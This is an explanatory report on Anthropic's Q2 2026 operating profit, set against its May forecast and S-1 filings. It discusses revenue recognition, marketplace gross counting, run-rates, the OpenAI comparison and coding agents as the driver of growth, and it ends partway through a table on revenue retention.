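# Anthropic's first operating profit: the second quarter of 2026

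## The May 2026 forecast and the results that followed

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Former OpenAI researchers led by siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it in 2021. It makes Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, write text and carry out longer jobs such as fixing a computer program. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors, customers reach Claude through Anthropic's own applications, a platform for developers building their own products, or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some pay a subscription and others pay for what they use.

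Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and against a public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A company files an S-1 with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its S-1 on 26 October 2026, giving outsiders their first detailed look at the company's finances.

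Until then, most of what the public knew about Anthropic's finances came from leaks and figures the company had shown investors. A leak in May 2026 revealed that Anthropic expected its first operating profit in the quarter from April to June. The actual profit was larger than forecast, but the company returned to an operating loss the following quarter.

### What the words in the accounts mean

Revenue is the money a company earns from its customers over a period, before any costs. Operating income, also called operating profit (or operating loss when negative), is revenue minus the costs of running the business. Net income, or net loss, is what remains after interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Fortune (2026) explained in August that investors can use operating profit to see whether a business is covering costs such as salaries, computing and research, but that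 the figure excludes interest and tax.

Anthropic's largest cost is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and cloud services on which AI models run. Compute is used mainly for training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs the finished model each time somebody uses it. The cost of a training run does not depend on how many customers the model later has, while the cost of inference grows with use. An AI company can therefore lose money in a period even when every sale brings in more than it costs to serve.

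Models read and write text in tokens, each often a short word or part of a longer one, and customers pay by the token. According to Sacra, in autumn 2026 Anthropic charged $2 per million tokens sent to its Sonnet 5.5 model and $10 per million tokens the model wrote in reply. A law firm that sent three million tokens of contracts and received half a million tokens of summaries would pay $6 plus $5, or $11. Anthropic would book the $11 as revenue, and the computing time used for the summaries would be a cost of inference.

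The accounts of an imaginary AI company show how the pieces fit together.

| Invented company, one quarter | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 |
| Compute for inference | −30 |
| Compute for training | −25 |
| Salaries, sales and offices | −30 |
| Pay in the form of shares | −10 |
| **Operating income** | **5** |
| Interest earned | 2 |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes | −60 |
| Tax | −1 |
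| **Net loss** | **−54** |

This company made $5 million from running its business but lost $54 million overall. Nearly all of the gap comes from the convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, the lenders' claim on the company also rises, and the company records the increase as a loss even though it has paid out no cash. Anthropic had a similar but much larger gap in the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for January to June and an operating loss of $693 million.

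Anthropic's May forecast left out the expense of pay in shares. Many young companies do the same when they describe their results, because this pay uses no cash. By leaving it out, the invented company could announce a profit of $15 million instead of $5 million.

### The report of 20 May

The Wall Street Journal published the forecast on 20 May 2026, after reviewing financial projections that Anthropic had given to investors. Reuters reported the same numbers later that day, citing an anonymous person familiar with the matter. Dastin and Soni (2026) wrote in *Anthropic nears first quarterly profit, agrees to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion monthly* that revenue could reach at least $10.9 billion in the June quarter, up from $4.8 billion in the March quarter, and that operating profit would be $559 million. According to Analytics Drift's *Anthropic Projects First Profitable Quarter With $10.9 Billion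 in Q2 Revenue*, CNBC and Bloomberg also confirmed the figures.

Several newsrooms confirmed that Anthropic was making these claims to investors, but none could verify that the claims were true. The Journal cautioned that it did not know which accounting methods Anthropic had used, since private companies do not have to follow the same reporting rules as public ones.

Anthropic was showing investors the projections because it was raising money from them. On 28 May, eight days after the story, the company announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. In February it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Investors in May were paying about two and a half times as much for the company, so it helped to be able to show them a projected first profit.

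The day after the Journal's story, the newsletter writer Zitron emphasized this timing in *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*. Zitron also found it suspicious that Anthropic could give such an exact profit figure before June had begun. The timing is a reason for caution, but the exactness is easier to explain because 50 of the quarter's 91 days had passed by 20 May. Quartz (2026) cited a CNBC report that Anthropic's 2026 revenue had already reached $10 billion. If that total ran to about the date of the story, about $5.2 billion of it came in the second quarter, and Anthropic needed another $5.7 billion in the remaining 41 days, or roughly $139 million a day.

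That was a little above the pace Anthropic had already reached. In May its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, passed $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. The quarter was already about half over, so the forecast assumed only a little more growth in the remaining six weeks.

Zitron also argued that a temporary discount on computing capacity had manufactured the profit. On the same day as the Journal's story, SpaceX, which rents capacity to Anthropic, disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June while the capacity came into service. The objection is serious because two months at the full rate would have cost $2.5 billion, so a reduction of a little over a fifth would have equaled the whole forecast profit. But a company still waiting for part of its capacity would ordinarily pay less, and Zitron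 did not know how large the reduction was. His argument is much more relevant to whether the profit would last than to whether Anthropic would report one.

### Growth over the quarter and growth over the year

Many accounts of the forecast gave a growth rate of 130 percent. That is growth over the first quarter's revenue of $4.8 billion, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic On Track for First Operating Profit as Revenue Surges* makes clear. Companies usually compare a quarter with the same quarter a year before, so a reader who sees the figure without its starting point could easily take it for annual growth. The Decoder's *Anthropic is about to become the first profitable AI lab*, for example, has revenue "jumping 130 percent" in the second quarter and does not give the starting point in that sentence.

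The arithmetic is slightly off, because a rise from $4.8 billion to $10.9 billion is 127 percent. The increase is 130 percent when measured from the first-quarter figure filed later, $4.731 billion.

*Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) put revenue for the second quarter of 2025 at $787 million, based on investor documents that Bloomberg's reporters saw in August. The May forecast was nearly 14 times that amount, an increase of about 1,285 percent. The quarter's final revenue was 14.7 times the year-earlier figure.

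Revenue from earlier quarters helps in judging how bold the forecast was. Sacra gives Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 and for the first nine months of that year, and Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives it for the first six months. Subtracting these figures gives revenue for the third and fourth quarters of 2025.

| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth over previous quarter (derived) |
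|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 0.787 | |
| July–September 2025 | 1.39 (derived) | 76% |
| October–December 2025 | 2.04 (derived) | 47% |
| January–March 2026 | 4.731 | 132% |
| April–June 2026 | 11.555 | 144% |

Revenue grew by about 132 percent in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic's forecast of 130 percent for the second in effect told investors that this rate would continue. That was a strong claim, because the same percentage growth on a larger base requires much more new revenue. Quarterly revenue had risen by $2.7 billion in the first quarter and would have to rise by more than $6 billion in the second to meet the forecast. It rose by $6.8 billion, which made second-quarter revenue two and a half times the $4.585 billion Anthropic earned in all of 2025.

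### Forecast against outcome

The first sign that Anthropic had beaten its forecast came in mid-August, in the documents that Lipschultz and Metz described. These showed preliminary revenue of more than $11.5 billion and positive adjusted operating income, Anthropic's own measure of profit, which excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable charges. The reporters warned that the numbers could still change, but they barely did. In the S-1, Anthropic reported revenue of $11,555 million for the quarter and operating income of $974 million.

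| $ million | Forecast, May | Preliminary, August | S-1, October | S-1 minus forecast (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10,900 or more | more than 11,500 | 11,555 | +655 |
| Operating costs (derived) | 10,341 | not given | 10,581 | +240 |
| Operating income | 559 | "positive", on the adjusted measure | 974 | +415 |

The costs in the table are revenue minus operating income. Revenue was $655 million, or 6 percent, above the forecast, while costs were about $240 million, or a little over 2 percent, above it. The remaining $415 million, about 63 percent of the extra revenue, went to operating income, which was 74 percent higher than Anthropic had told investors to expect.

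Operating income exceeded the forecast by 74 percent, a large percentage mostly because the forecast profit was a small difference between two very large numbers, revenue and costs. If Anthropic had forecast revenue exactly but misjudged costs by 1 percent, profit would have differed from the forecast by $103 million, or nearly a fifth. Costs 6 percent above plan would have eliminated the profit. Operating income rose from 5.1 percent of revenue in the forecast to 8.4 percent in the result.

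The $974 million also fits the half-year accounts. Nolan gives an operating loss of $693 million for January to June, which implies a first-quarter loss of about $1,667 million, only partly offset by the second-quarter profit. The quarterly figures are unaudited, but they are more credible than the numbers in the May materials because a company that misstates its results in a registration statement is liable to the people who buy its shares.

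The two profit figures in the table are not directly comparable, though. PYMNTS reported that the $559 million forecast included the cost of training models but excluded pay in shares, which is a large cost. The $974 million result is the profit after all operating costs, including pay in shares.

Adjusted operating income is the measure in the S-1 most comparable to the forecast. Nolan gives it as 19 percent of revenue for the second quarter, or about $2.2 billion, roughly four times the forecast. On this basis Anthropic's costs were about $9.4 billion, against the $10.3 billion that the forecast implied. The company therefore seems to have spent around $1 billion less than planned while selling more than planned. The apparent $240 million overrun seems to come from including pay in shares, which the forecast had left out.

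Compute accounts for perhaps half of the saving. Anthropic had told investors to expect compute costs of 56 cents per dollar of revenue, or about $6.1 billion, and Tully puts the actual figure at $5.6 billion. The source of the other half is less clear. The adjusted measure also leaves out non-cash charitable charges, and PYMNTS does not mention whether the May forecast did the same. If the forecast included them, part of the saving is only a difference in definition. Because the 19 percent is rounded, the $2.2 billion is also uncertain by about $60 million either way.

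The adjusted figure is the better one for judging the forecast, and it shows that Anthropic was a good deal too cautious about its own quarter. To judge whether the business covered its costs, it is better to use the $974 million, which counts the shares given to employees. Those shares are a real expense even though no cash changes hands, because they leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Anthropic made an operating profit with that expense included, which is a harder standard than the one it used in May.

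Zitron had dismissed the forecast as a profit on a non-standard measure, for a company that did not have to publish its accounts. Five months later Anthropic published its accounts, and its profit on the standard measure was larger than the non-standard forecast. This answers that part of Zitron's case, but not the argument about the SpaceX discount, because a temporary discount raises profit on either measure.

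### The warning about the rest of the year

Anthropic warned in its investor materials that it might not stay profitable for the full year because it planned to spend more on computing. The Journal reported the warning and PYMNTS repeated it, but headlines about a first profit left it out.

"Profitable for the full year" can mean either that 2026 as a whole ends with a profit or that no later quarter returns to a loss. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million for the first half, even with the second quarter's profit included, so under the first meaning it had to earn that much between July and December to break even for the year.

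On the second reading, the warning came true immediately by the standard accounting measure. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which brought its loss for the first nine months to $1.26 billion. On the adjusted measure, which is closer to the one used for the May forecast, it stayed profitable, with a margin of 15 percent according to Sacra. An investor using the terms of the May materials could therefore have concluded in November that the warning had not yet come true.

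The May forecast also had not replaced the longer-range guidance that Anthropic gave investors in the summer of 2025, when it did not expect a full-year profit until at least 2028. A company can have a profitable quarter and still lose money for the year, or for several years. In the S-1, Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of rising costs and further losses. Companies tend to make the risk section of a prospectus as pessimistic as they can, because disclosed risks are harder to sue over. But this warning matched what Anthropic had told its private investors in May, and the new accounts in the amended S-1, filed a week after the original, included the third-quarter loss.

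## What Anthropic counts as revenue

Most of the $11,555 million in revenue that Anthropic reported for the second quarter came from charges for tokens. Customers who pay by use supplied 80 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). Subscriptions supplied the rest, which works out at about $3.3 billion. In 2025, usage charges brought in about $3.8 billion and subscriptions $789 million, according to *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症”* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 金融界 that relayed press reports on a confidential draft of the prospectus. Anthropic therefore earned about four times as much from subscriptions in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, though it still expects usage charges to supply the great majority of its revenue.

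### When a sale becomes revenue

Under US accounting rules, a company records revenue as it delivers a service, regardless of when the customer pays. Four hypothetical sales illustrate this for a quarter that ends on 30 June.

| Invented sale | Cash in by 30 June | Revenue for the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| A developer uses $500 of tokens in June and pays the bill in July | $0 | $500 |
| A developer buys $1,000 of credit on 20 June and uses $300 of it by 30 June | $1,000 | $300 |
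| A subscriber pays $240 on 1 June for a year of Claude | $240 | $20 |
| A company agrees on 1 June to spend $12 million over a year, uses $400,000 of tokens in June and pays in July | $0 | $400,000 |

The developer who bought credit has $700 left at the end of June. Anthropic has the cash but still owes the service, so the $700 is a liability until the developer uses it. Anthropic counts a subscription payment as revenue over the period it covers, even if the subscriber never opens Claude. Signing the $12 million contract does not by itself add to revenue.

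Cash and revenue can therefore differ. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, despite an operating loss of $693 million. Franzen reports that Anthropic attributed the improvement in cash flow partly to when customers paid it and when it paid suppliers. Another part of the gap is pay in shares, which came to $2.2 billion in the half, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

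Much of this revenue comes from customers with no long-term commitment. Most large customers can reduce or stop their spending at any time, and revenue from a customer who pays by the token ends the day they stop using Claude.

### Sales through cloud marketplaces

Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A company that already rents servers from Amazon, for example, can add Claude to its account. Amazon then bills the customer and receives a share of the sale.

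Sales through Amazon and Google grew from 11 percent of revenue in 2023 to 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, according to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese account of what Reuters found in the draft prospectus. Anthropic put the share at 44 percent, including Microsoft, in its amended S-1, which Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) cite in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. So the marketplaces' share seems to have stopped rising in 2026, although the amounts are much larger. If 44 percent applies to all of Anthropic's $33.2 billion in revenue from January to September, about $14.6 billion came through the three marketplaces.

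Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue and records the partner's share as an expense, under "sales, marketing and partnerships". Accountants call this the gross method. The alternative, the net method, counts only what is left after the partner takes its share.

Whether a company counts the full sale price as revenue or only its share depends on whether it is the principal in the sale, the party that controls the service and is responsible for providing it. A hotel that sells a $100 room through a booking website counts the full $100 as revenue and the website's commission as a cost. A novelist whose publisher sells a $20 book counts only the royalty. Anthropic considers itself the principal, like the hotel, on the grounds that it sets the price and delivers the service.

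Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude through a marketplace and the partner takes $20. The other costs are also invented.

| One $100 sale | Counted in full | Counted net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Partner's share | −$20 | already left out |
| Compute to serve the customer | −$40 | −$40 |
| Other costs | −$30 | −$30 |
| **Operating profit** | **$10** | **$10** |
| Operating profit as a share of revenue | 10% | 12.5% |
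| Gross margin, with compute as the only direct cost | 60% | 50% |
| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | 40 cents | 50 cents |

The company's operating profit is $10 either way. Full counting raises its revenue and gross margin and lowers its compute cost per dollar of revenue. It also lowers its operating margin, because the same $10 is a smaller share of revenue. Anthropic could not have created its second-quarter profit by choosing this method.

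Anthropic's real partners took less than the $20 in the example. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid Amazon and Google about $351 million in 2025 on $2.16 billion of sales, or roughly 16 cents per dollar. The payments equaled 7.7 percent of Anthropic's total revenue. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), a person familiar with Anthropic's finances gave a similar estimate for 2026, saying that net counting would lower the company's revenue by 6 to 10 percent.

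If partners still took 16 cents per dollar and marketplaces carried 44 percent of sales in the second quarter, net counting would reduce revenue by roughly $0.8 billion, to about $10.7 billion. Operating income would still be $974 million, but it would be 9.1 percent of revenue instead of 8.4 percent. Compute cost per dollar of revenue would rise from 48 cents to about 52 cents.

Some press reports give margins that leave out the partners' share. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic's gross margin was above 80 percent before payments to partners and the cost of training. Subtracting 7 cents per dollar for partners would lower an 80 percent margin to about 73 percent, still before training costs.

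### The dispute over full counting

OpenAI has told its investors and employees that counting these sales in full inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, Reuters reported in June. Anthropic says it follows established accounting standards and is the principal in the sales.

Both are right on the facts they cite. In July, Anthropic reported sales at a pace of $65 billion a year. A reduction of 6 to 10 percent would take away $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion and leave at least nine-tenths of the revenue in place. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

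The case for Anthropic as principal is fairly strong because it has direct contracts with customers who buy through the marketplaces, but its control over those sales has limits. Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60 percent of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025. Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus that a dispute or delay in collecting that money could hurt its cash flow even where it had its own contract with the customer, and that cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms. These providers also sell competing models and supply much of Anthropic's computing power, so they are less like a booking website than the hotel comparison suggests.

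Strauss and O'Reilly have a different objection. Anthropic does not disclose how much it earns through each marketplace or how much it pays each partner, so outsiders can estimate only the average share that partners take. If one partner took 10 cents per dollar and another took 25, and customers moved from the first to the second, Anthropic's profit would fall while its revenue stayed the same, and investors would have trouble finding the cause. Following the accounting rules does not answer this objection, because a correct average can still hide the shift.

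### OpenAI's figures and a fair comparison

OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales made through partners. Both companies' methods comply with US accounting rules, but comparing their published totals overstates Anthropic's lead. The problem became prominent in autumn 2026, when OpenAI's reported annualized revenue fell by $20 billion in nine days.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 29 September that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown by more than 70 percent since the start of the third quarter, to almost $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that it was close to $50 billion at the end of September. Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the higher figure was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method.

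Other accounts of the $70 billion figure's origin conflict with one another, as Dina (2026) shows in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at an event, but a source told CNN that it had not come from OpenAI. The Information traced it to one unnamed investor, who estimated it after OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the annualized figure had grown 70 percent between the end of June and the end of September.

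The Information's version fits better with earlier reports, which put OpenAI's annualized revenue above $40 billion in mid-August. If annualized revenue grew 70 percent over the quarter to $50 billion, it was about $29 billion at the end of June, and steady growth would have brought it to about $38 billion by mid-August, close to the reported figure. Adding the full 70 percent to $40 billion, which gives $68 billion, would be a mistake because about half of the quarter's growth had probably already happened by mid-August.

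A difference in accounting, on the other hand, could explain the whole gap only if partners kept $20 billion out of $70 billion, or 29 cents of every dollar of OpenAI's sales, including its direct sales, compared with 7 or 8 cents at Anthropic. The figure could be that high if the investors added everything Microsoft earns from selling OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. But OpenAI stopped receiving a share of that revenue around April, so crediting it with the full amount would be odd. The $20 billion revision is therefore poor evidence of how much counting sales in full adds to any company's revenue.

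A person with knowledge of the $40 billion August figure told The Information that it included the revenue from Microsoft, even though OpenAI had stopped receiving that revenue months earlier.

A fair comparison would count partner sales the same way for both companies, cover the same dates, leave out income that has ended and, where possible, use revenue actually earned. Such a comparison is fairly easy for 2025. OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion, according to audited accounts cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, and Anthropic's was $4.585 billion. Net counting would lower Anthropic's total by only about $0.35 billion, so OpenAI's revenue was about three times Anthropic's on either method.

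By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in revenue. Axios compared Anthropic's $65 billion with OpenAI's $40 billion and found that Anthropic would still lead by $19 billion to $21 billion on a net basis. The two figures date from a few weeks apart, but that gap cannot explain a lead of that size.

### Run-rate revenue

The $65 billion and $40 billion in that comparison are run-rates, and neither company had brought in that much in a year. According to a Reuters Breakingviews definition that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic calculates its figure by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplying a month's subscription income by 12, and adding the results.

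Every 28-day window contains four weekends, and 13 windows make 364 days. If Anthropic sold $2.9 billion of tokens in 28 days and took $780 million in subscriptions in a month, its run-rate would be $37.7 billion plus $9.4 billion, or about $47 billion, the figure it reported in May. It would have earned less than $4 billion in that period.

Readers can check the run-rates against the revenue in the filed accounts. Capefearadvisors cites an announcement that put the run-rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

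| Reported run-rate | Revenue in that quarter | Quarter multiplied by four (derived) | Revenue in the 12 months to the quarter's end (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion, end of 2025 | $2.04 billion (derived) | $8.2 billion | $4.6 billion |
| $47 billion, May 2026 | $11.555 billion | $46.2 billion | $19.7 billion |
| $65 billion, July 2026 | $16.956 billion | $67.8 billion | $35.3 billion |

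The run-rates are good measures of pace. Each is within about 10 percent of four times the quarter's revenue, and the $47 billion figure from the middle of the second quarter is within 2 percent. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have picked unusually good weeks to multiply. The run-rates would badly overstate annual revenue, however, since each is roughly double or more the revenue of the matching twelve months.

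They are no better as forecasts. The $9 billion figure from the end of 2025 was far too low as a forecast for 2026, because Anthropic's revenue exceeded that in the second quarter alone. The July figure could easily be too high. For 2026 revenue to reach $65 billion, Anthropic would need almost $32 billion in the last three months of the year, nearly twice its third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic's revenue growth seems to have slowed after July. The July run-rate amounts to about $178 million a day, and the average for the whole third quarter was about $184 million a day, only 3 or 4 percent more. The daily pace had risen by 38 percent between May and July. The third-quarter total leaves little room for a surge after July, although Mills wrote in September that Anthropic's revenue was "continuing to surge". The slowdown is an estimate, because the July figure is rounded and Anthropic may not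 count sales in a run-rate exactly as it does in its accounts.

Many software companies report a similar measure, annual recurring revenue, which is usually based on fixed-term subscriptions. Most of Anthropic's run-rate instead rests on the assumption that customers will use as many tokens next month as they did last month. Last year's revenue is even less informative for a company that grew this quickly, so using run-rate is reasonable as long as the reader knows its date. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended S-1 included a place for Anthropic's run-rate as of 31 October but left the number blank.

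### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic estimated in the S-1 that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies. Nolan reported the estimate among the risks that Anthropic disclosed to investors. At that rate, $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion of the first half's $16.3 billion in revenue would have come from these customers.

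The estimate could overstate or understate forbidden use. It covers revenue from customers who broke the rules, some of whom may have used Claude mostly for permitted work, and it leaves out violators Anthropic has not caught.

Such sales can still count as revenue, because Anthropic delivered the service and charged for it. But a company that enforces its rules should expect to lose many of these customers. Their spending also enters the run-rate, so a customer who spent $1 million on tokens in July would add $13 million to July's run-rate, even if Anthropic closed the account in August.

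For the second quarter, 5 to 7 percent of revenue would be $580 million to $810 million, equal to most of the $974 million operating profit. Without the violators, the profit would probably have been smaller, but by less than the revenue they brought in. Anthropic would have needed less computing power for inference and paid less to its marketplace partners. It might also have sold some of the freed capacity to other customers, since it has said that it sometimes wanted more computing capacity than cloud providers would supply.

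## Coding tools and agents as the source of growth

Customers who pay by use supply about four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue, so the company grows mainly when they use more tokens, either by asking Claude more questions or by giving it longer jobs. Most explanations of Anthropic's growth in 2026 emphasize longer jobs, especially programming tasks that developers hand over entirely. One such task can use several hundred times as many tokens as a chat answer.

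### What Claude's agents do

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, to take many steps toward a goal. Anthropic's agent for programmers is Claude Code. According to Sacra, a developer gives Claude Code a task, and it reads the project's files, edits them, runs tests and returns the changes for review. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and launched it publicly in May.

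If an online shop sometimes charges customers sales tax twice, a developer can describe the problem to Claude Code, which searches the shop's code for every place that calculates tax. It might find that the checkout page and the invoicing program both add the tax, remove one calculation and run the shop's tests. If two tests fail because they still expect the old total, it corrects them and runs all the tests again. The developer then reads the changes and decides whether to accept them.

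The model only reads and writes text. When it writes a request to open a file or run a test, a separate program carries out the request and sends back the result. Each exchange is a model call. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program must resend the original task, the files already opened and all earlier results each time.

Anthropic launched a similar agent for office work, Claude Cowork, as a research preview in January 2026. It can open files, move between applications and carry out multi-step tasks. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that adoption of Cowork "outpaced" that of Claude Code at the same point after launch. But Cowork had an easier start, because Anthropic was much larger by then than in February 2025, when Claude Code launched. In September, Anthropic began merging Cowork with its ordinary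 chat application so users can move from a quick question to a long task in one conversation.

### Tokens in a chat and in a coding task

The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the difference arises. The chat is a short question with some background instructions. The coding task is a small bug fix that takes 30 model calls. After each call, the record the model must read grows by 2,000 tokens, with 500 written by the model and 1,500 returned by the tools.

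| Invented example | One chat answer | One coding task |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 30 |
| Tokens read in the first call | 1,500 | 20,000 |
| Tokens read in the last call | 1,500 | 78,000 |
| Tokens written per call | 500 | 500 |
| Total tokens read | 1,500 | 1,470,000 |
| Total tokens written | 500 | 15,000 |
| **All tokens** | **2,000** | **1,485,000** |

The coding task uses about 740 times as many tokens as the chat. The model reads an average of 49,000 tokens in each of its 30 calls, or 1.47 million in total. All but 78,000 of these are tokens it has already read.

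Retries also use many tokens for the same reason. If a failed test required ten more calls, the number of calls would rise by a third, but the tokens read would rise by 61 percent, to 2.36 million. Agents can limit this growth by summarizing or discarding old material.

The customer's bill rises less steeply than the token count. At Sonnet 5.5's prices of $2 and $10 per million tokens, the chat costs $0.008 and the coding task $3.09. Anthropic also charges less for text that a customer sends repeatedly. If that discount were 90 percent, the task would cost about $0.58, roughly 70 times as much as the chat.

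Anthropic reported, according to Sacra, that about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours while searching biological data. That is about 221,000 tokens per agent, less than in the invented bug fix but still more than in 100 chat answers. It is unclear whether the total includes text the agents reread, and counting it or not could change the total several times over.

A company can therefore spend far more on Claude without adding users. On these assumptions, it would pay a total of $1.60 a day for twenty developers who each ask Claude ten questions, and about $117 a day if each gave Claude ten coding tasks instead.

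### Claude Code's reported revenue

Anthropic announced in December 2025 that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue in November, six months after its public launch. By the time of Anthropic's February 2026 funding announcement, Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year, according to UK Investor Magazine's *Anthropic raises $30 Billion funding at $380 billion valuation* (2026).

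Figures for the whole company are easier to find. Willison's *Anthropic acquires Bun* (2025) collected several that Anthropic published during 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) gave the total for February. Anthropic (2026) announced the May figure. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) attributed the July figure to one unnamed person. Anthropic put the October figure in a filing, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) noted.

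| Date | Claude Code run-rate | Whole-company run-rate | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | not yet on sale | $1 billion | Anthropic |
| August 2025 | not in these figures | $5 billion | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | not in these figures | $7 billion | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | not in these figures | Anthropic |
| End of 2025 | about $1.25 billion or less (derived) | about $9 billion | Anthropic |
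| February 2026 | more than $2.5 billion | $14 billion | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | not in these figures | more than $47 billion | Anthropic |
| End of July 2026 | not in these figures | more than $65 billion | Press report, unnamed source |
| 31 October 2026 | not in these figures | about $81 billion | Anthropic filing |

In November 2025, Claude Code's $1 billion was only 11 to 14 percent of Anthropic's total, which was between $7 billion and $9 billion. That was a smaller share than its reputation suggested. Willison, for example, had suspected that it accounted for a large part of that year's growth.

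Claude Code's share of Anthropic's run-rate revenue then rose to about 18 percent in February. Total run-rate revenue had grown by $5 billion since the end of December, and Claude Code accounted for at least a quarter of that increase. It was growing faster than the rest of the company just before the jump in revenue that produced the first operating profit.

No public source splits second-quarter revenue by product. The split between usage charges and subscriptions does not show how much came from Claude Code, which earns revenue from both. If Claude Code's share of revenue had stayed at 18 percent, the last figure published before the quarter began, it would have brought in about $2.1 billion of the quarter's $11.6 billion. Its share had been rising, so the real amount may be higher.

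Claude Code's revenue also leaves out part of the demand for coding, because other companies sell programming tools that run on Claude and pay Anthropic for the tokens. It is therefore plausible that coding as a whole was the largest source of growth, even though Claude Code supplied less than a fifth of revenue in February. Analytics Drift (2026) called business adoption of Claude Code the "growth engine", but gave customer counts as evidence and no breakdown of revenue.

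The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* listed demand for coding first among the sources of growth, followed by Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software. Mythos probably contributed less to sales directly because Anthropic restricts access to it, but it may have persuaded some companies to buy other Claude models.

Low spending on users who do not write code indirectly supports the coding explanation. Rijo reports from the S-1 that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each such user of Claude Enterprise, the version for large organizations. A company would need more than 110 of these users to reach $100,000 a year. Analytics Drift mentions that the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb was giving Claude to 30,000 employees, which at that average would bring in less than $27 million a year.

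### The number and size of customers

More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the twelve months to 30 September 2026. Tully puts the number a year earlier at 950. More than 1,900 customers brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million.

The number of customers spending more than $100,000 grew 12.5 times in a year, almost as fast as revenue for January to September, which grew about 13 times. If a handful of customers had caused most of the growth, revenue would have risen much faster than the number of large customers. The count does not show how many of these customers were new, because it also includes existing customers whose spending rose past $100,000, such as a company that went from $5,000 to $150,000.

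According to Sacra, customers who spent more than $100,000 supplied $26.1 billion, or 74 percent, of revenue over the twelve months, an average of about $2.2 million each. If each had spent only the minimum for its group, the total would have been a little over $5 billion, so many must spend far more than the minimum.

About 40 million smaller customers supplied the other $9.2 billion. They paid an average of about $230 a year, close to the $240 annual price of Claude's basic $20-a-month subscription.

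These counts run to the end of September, three months after the profitable quarter. Closer to the quarter, Analytics Drift reported that the number of customers spending more than $1 million a year doubled from about 500 in February to more than 1,000 in April. That fits a quarter in which revenue more than doubled. The April count may have used each customer's current pace of spending, while the September count used twelve months of actual revenue, so the increase from 1,000 to 1,900 could understate the growth.

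### What 900 percent retention means

Net revenue retention measures how much a company's existing customers have increased or reduced their spending. Companies usually calculate it by dividing the total that customers from a year ago pay now by the total they paid then. This counts customers who have left as zero and excludes those who joined during the year. Anthropic's figure was about 900 percent at the end of September.

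| Invented customer | Paid a year ago | Pays now |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Bank | $80,000 | $400,000 |
| Design studio | $10,000 | $0 |
| **Customers a year ago** | **$100,000** | **$900,000** |
| Insurer, joined in March | not yet a customer | $300,000 |

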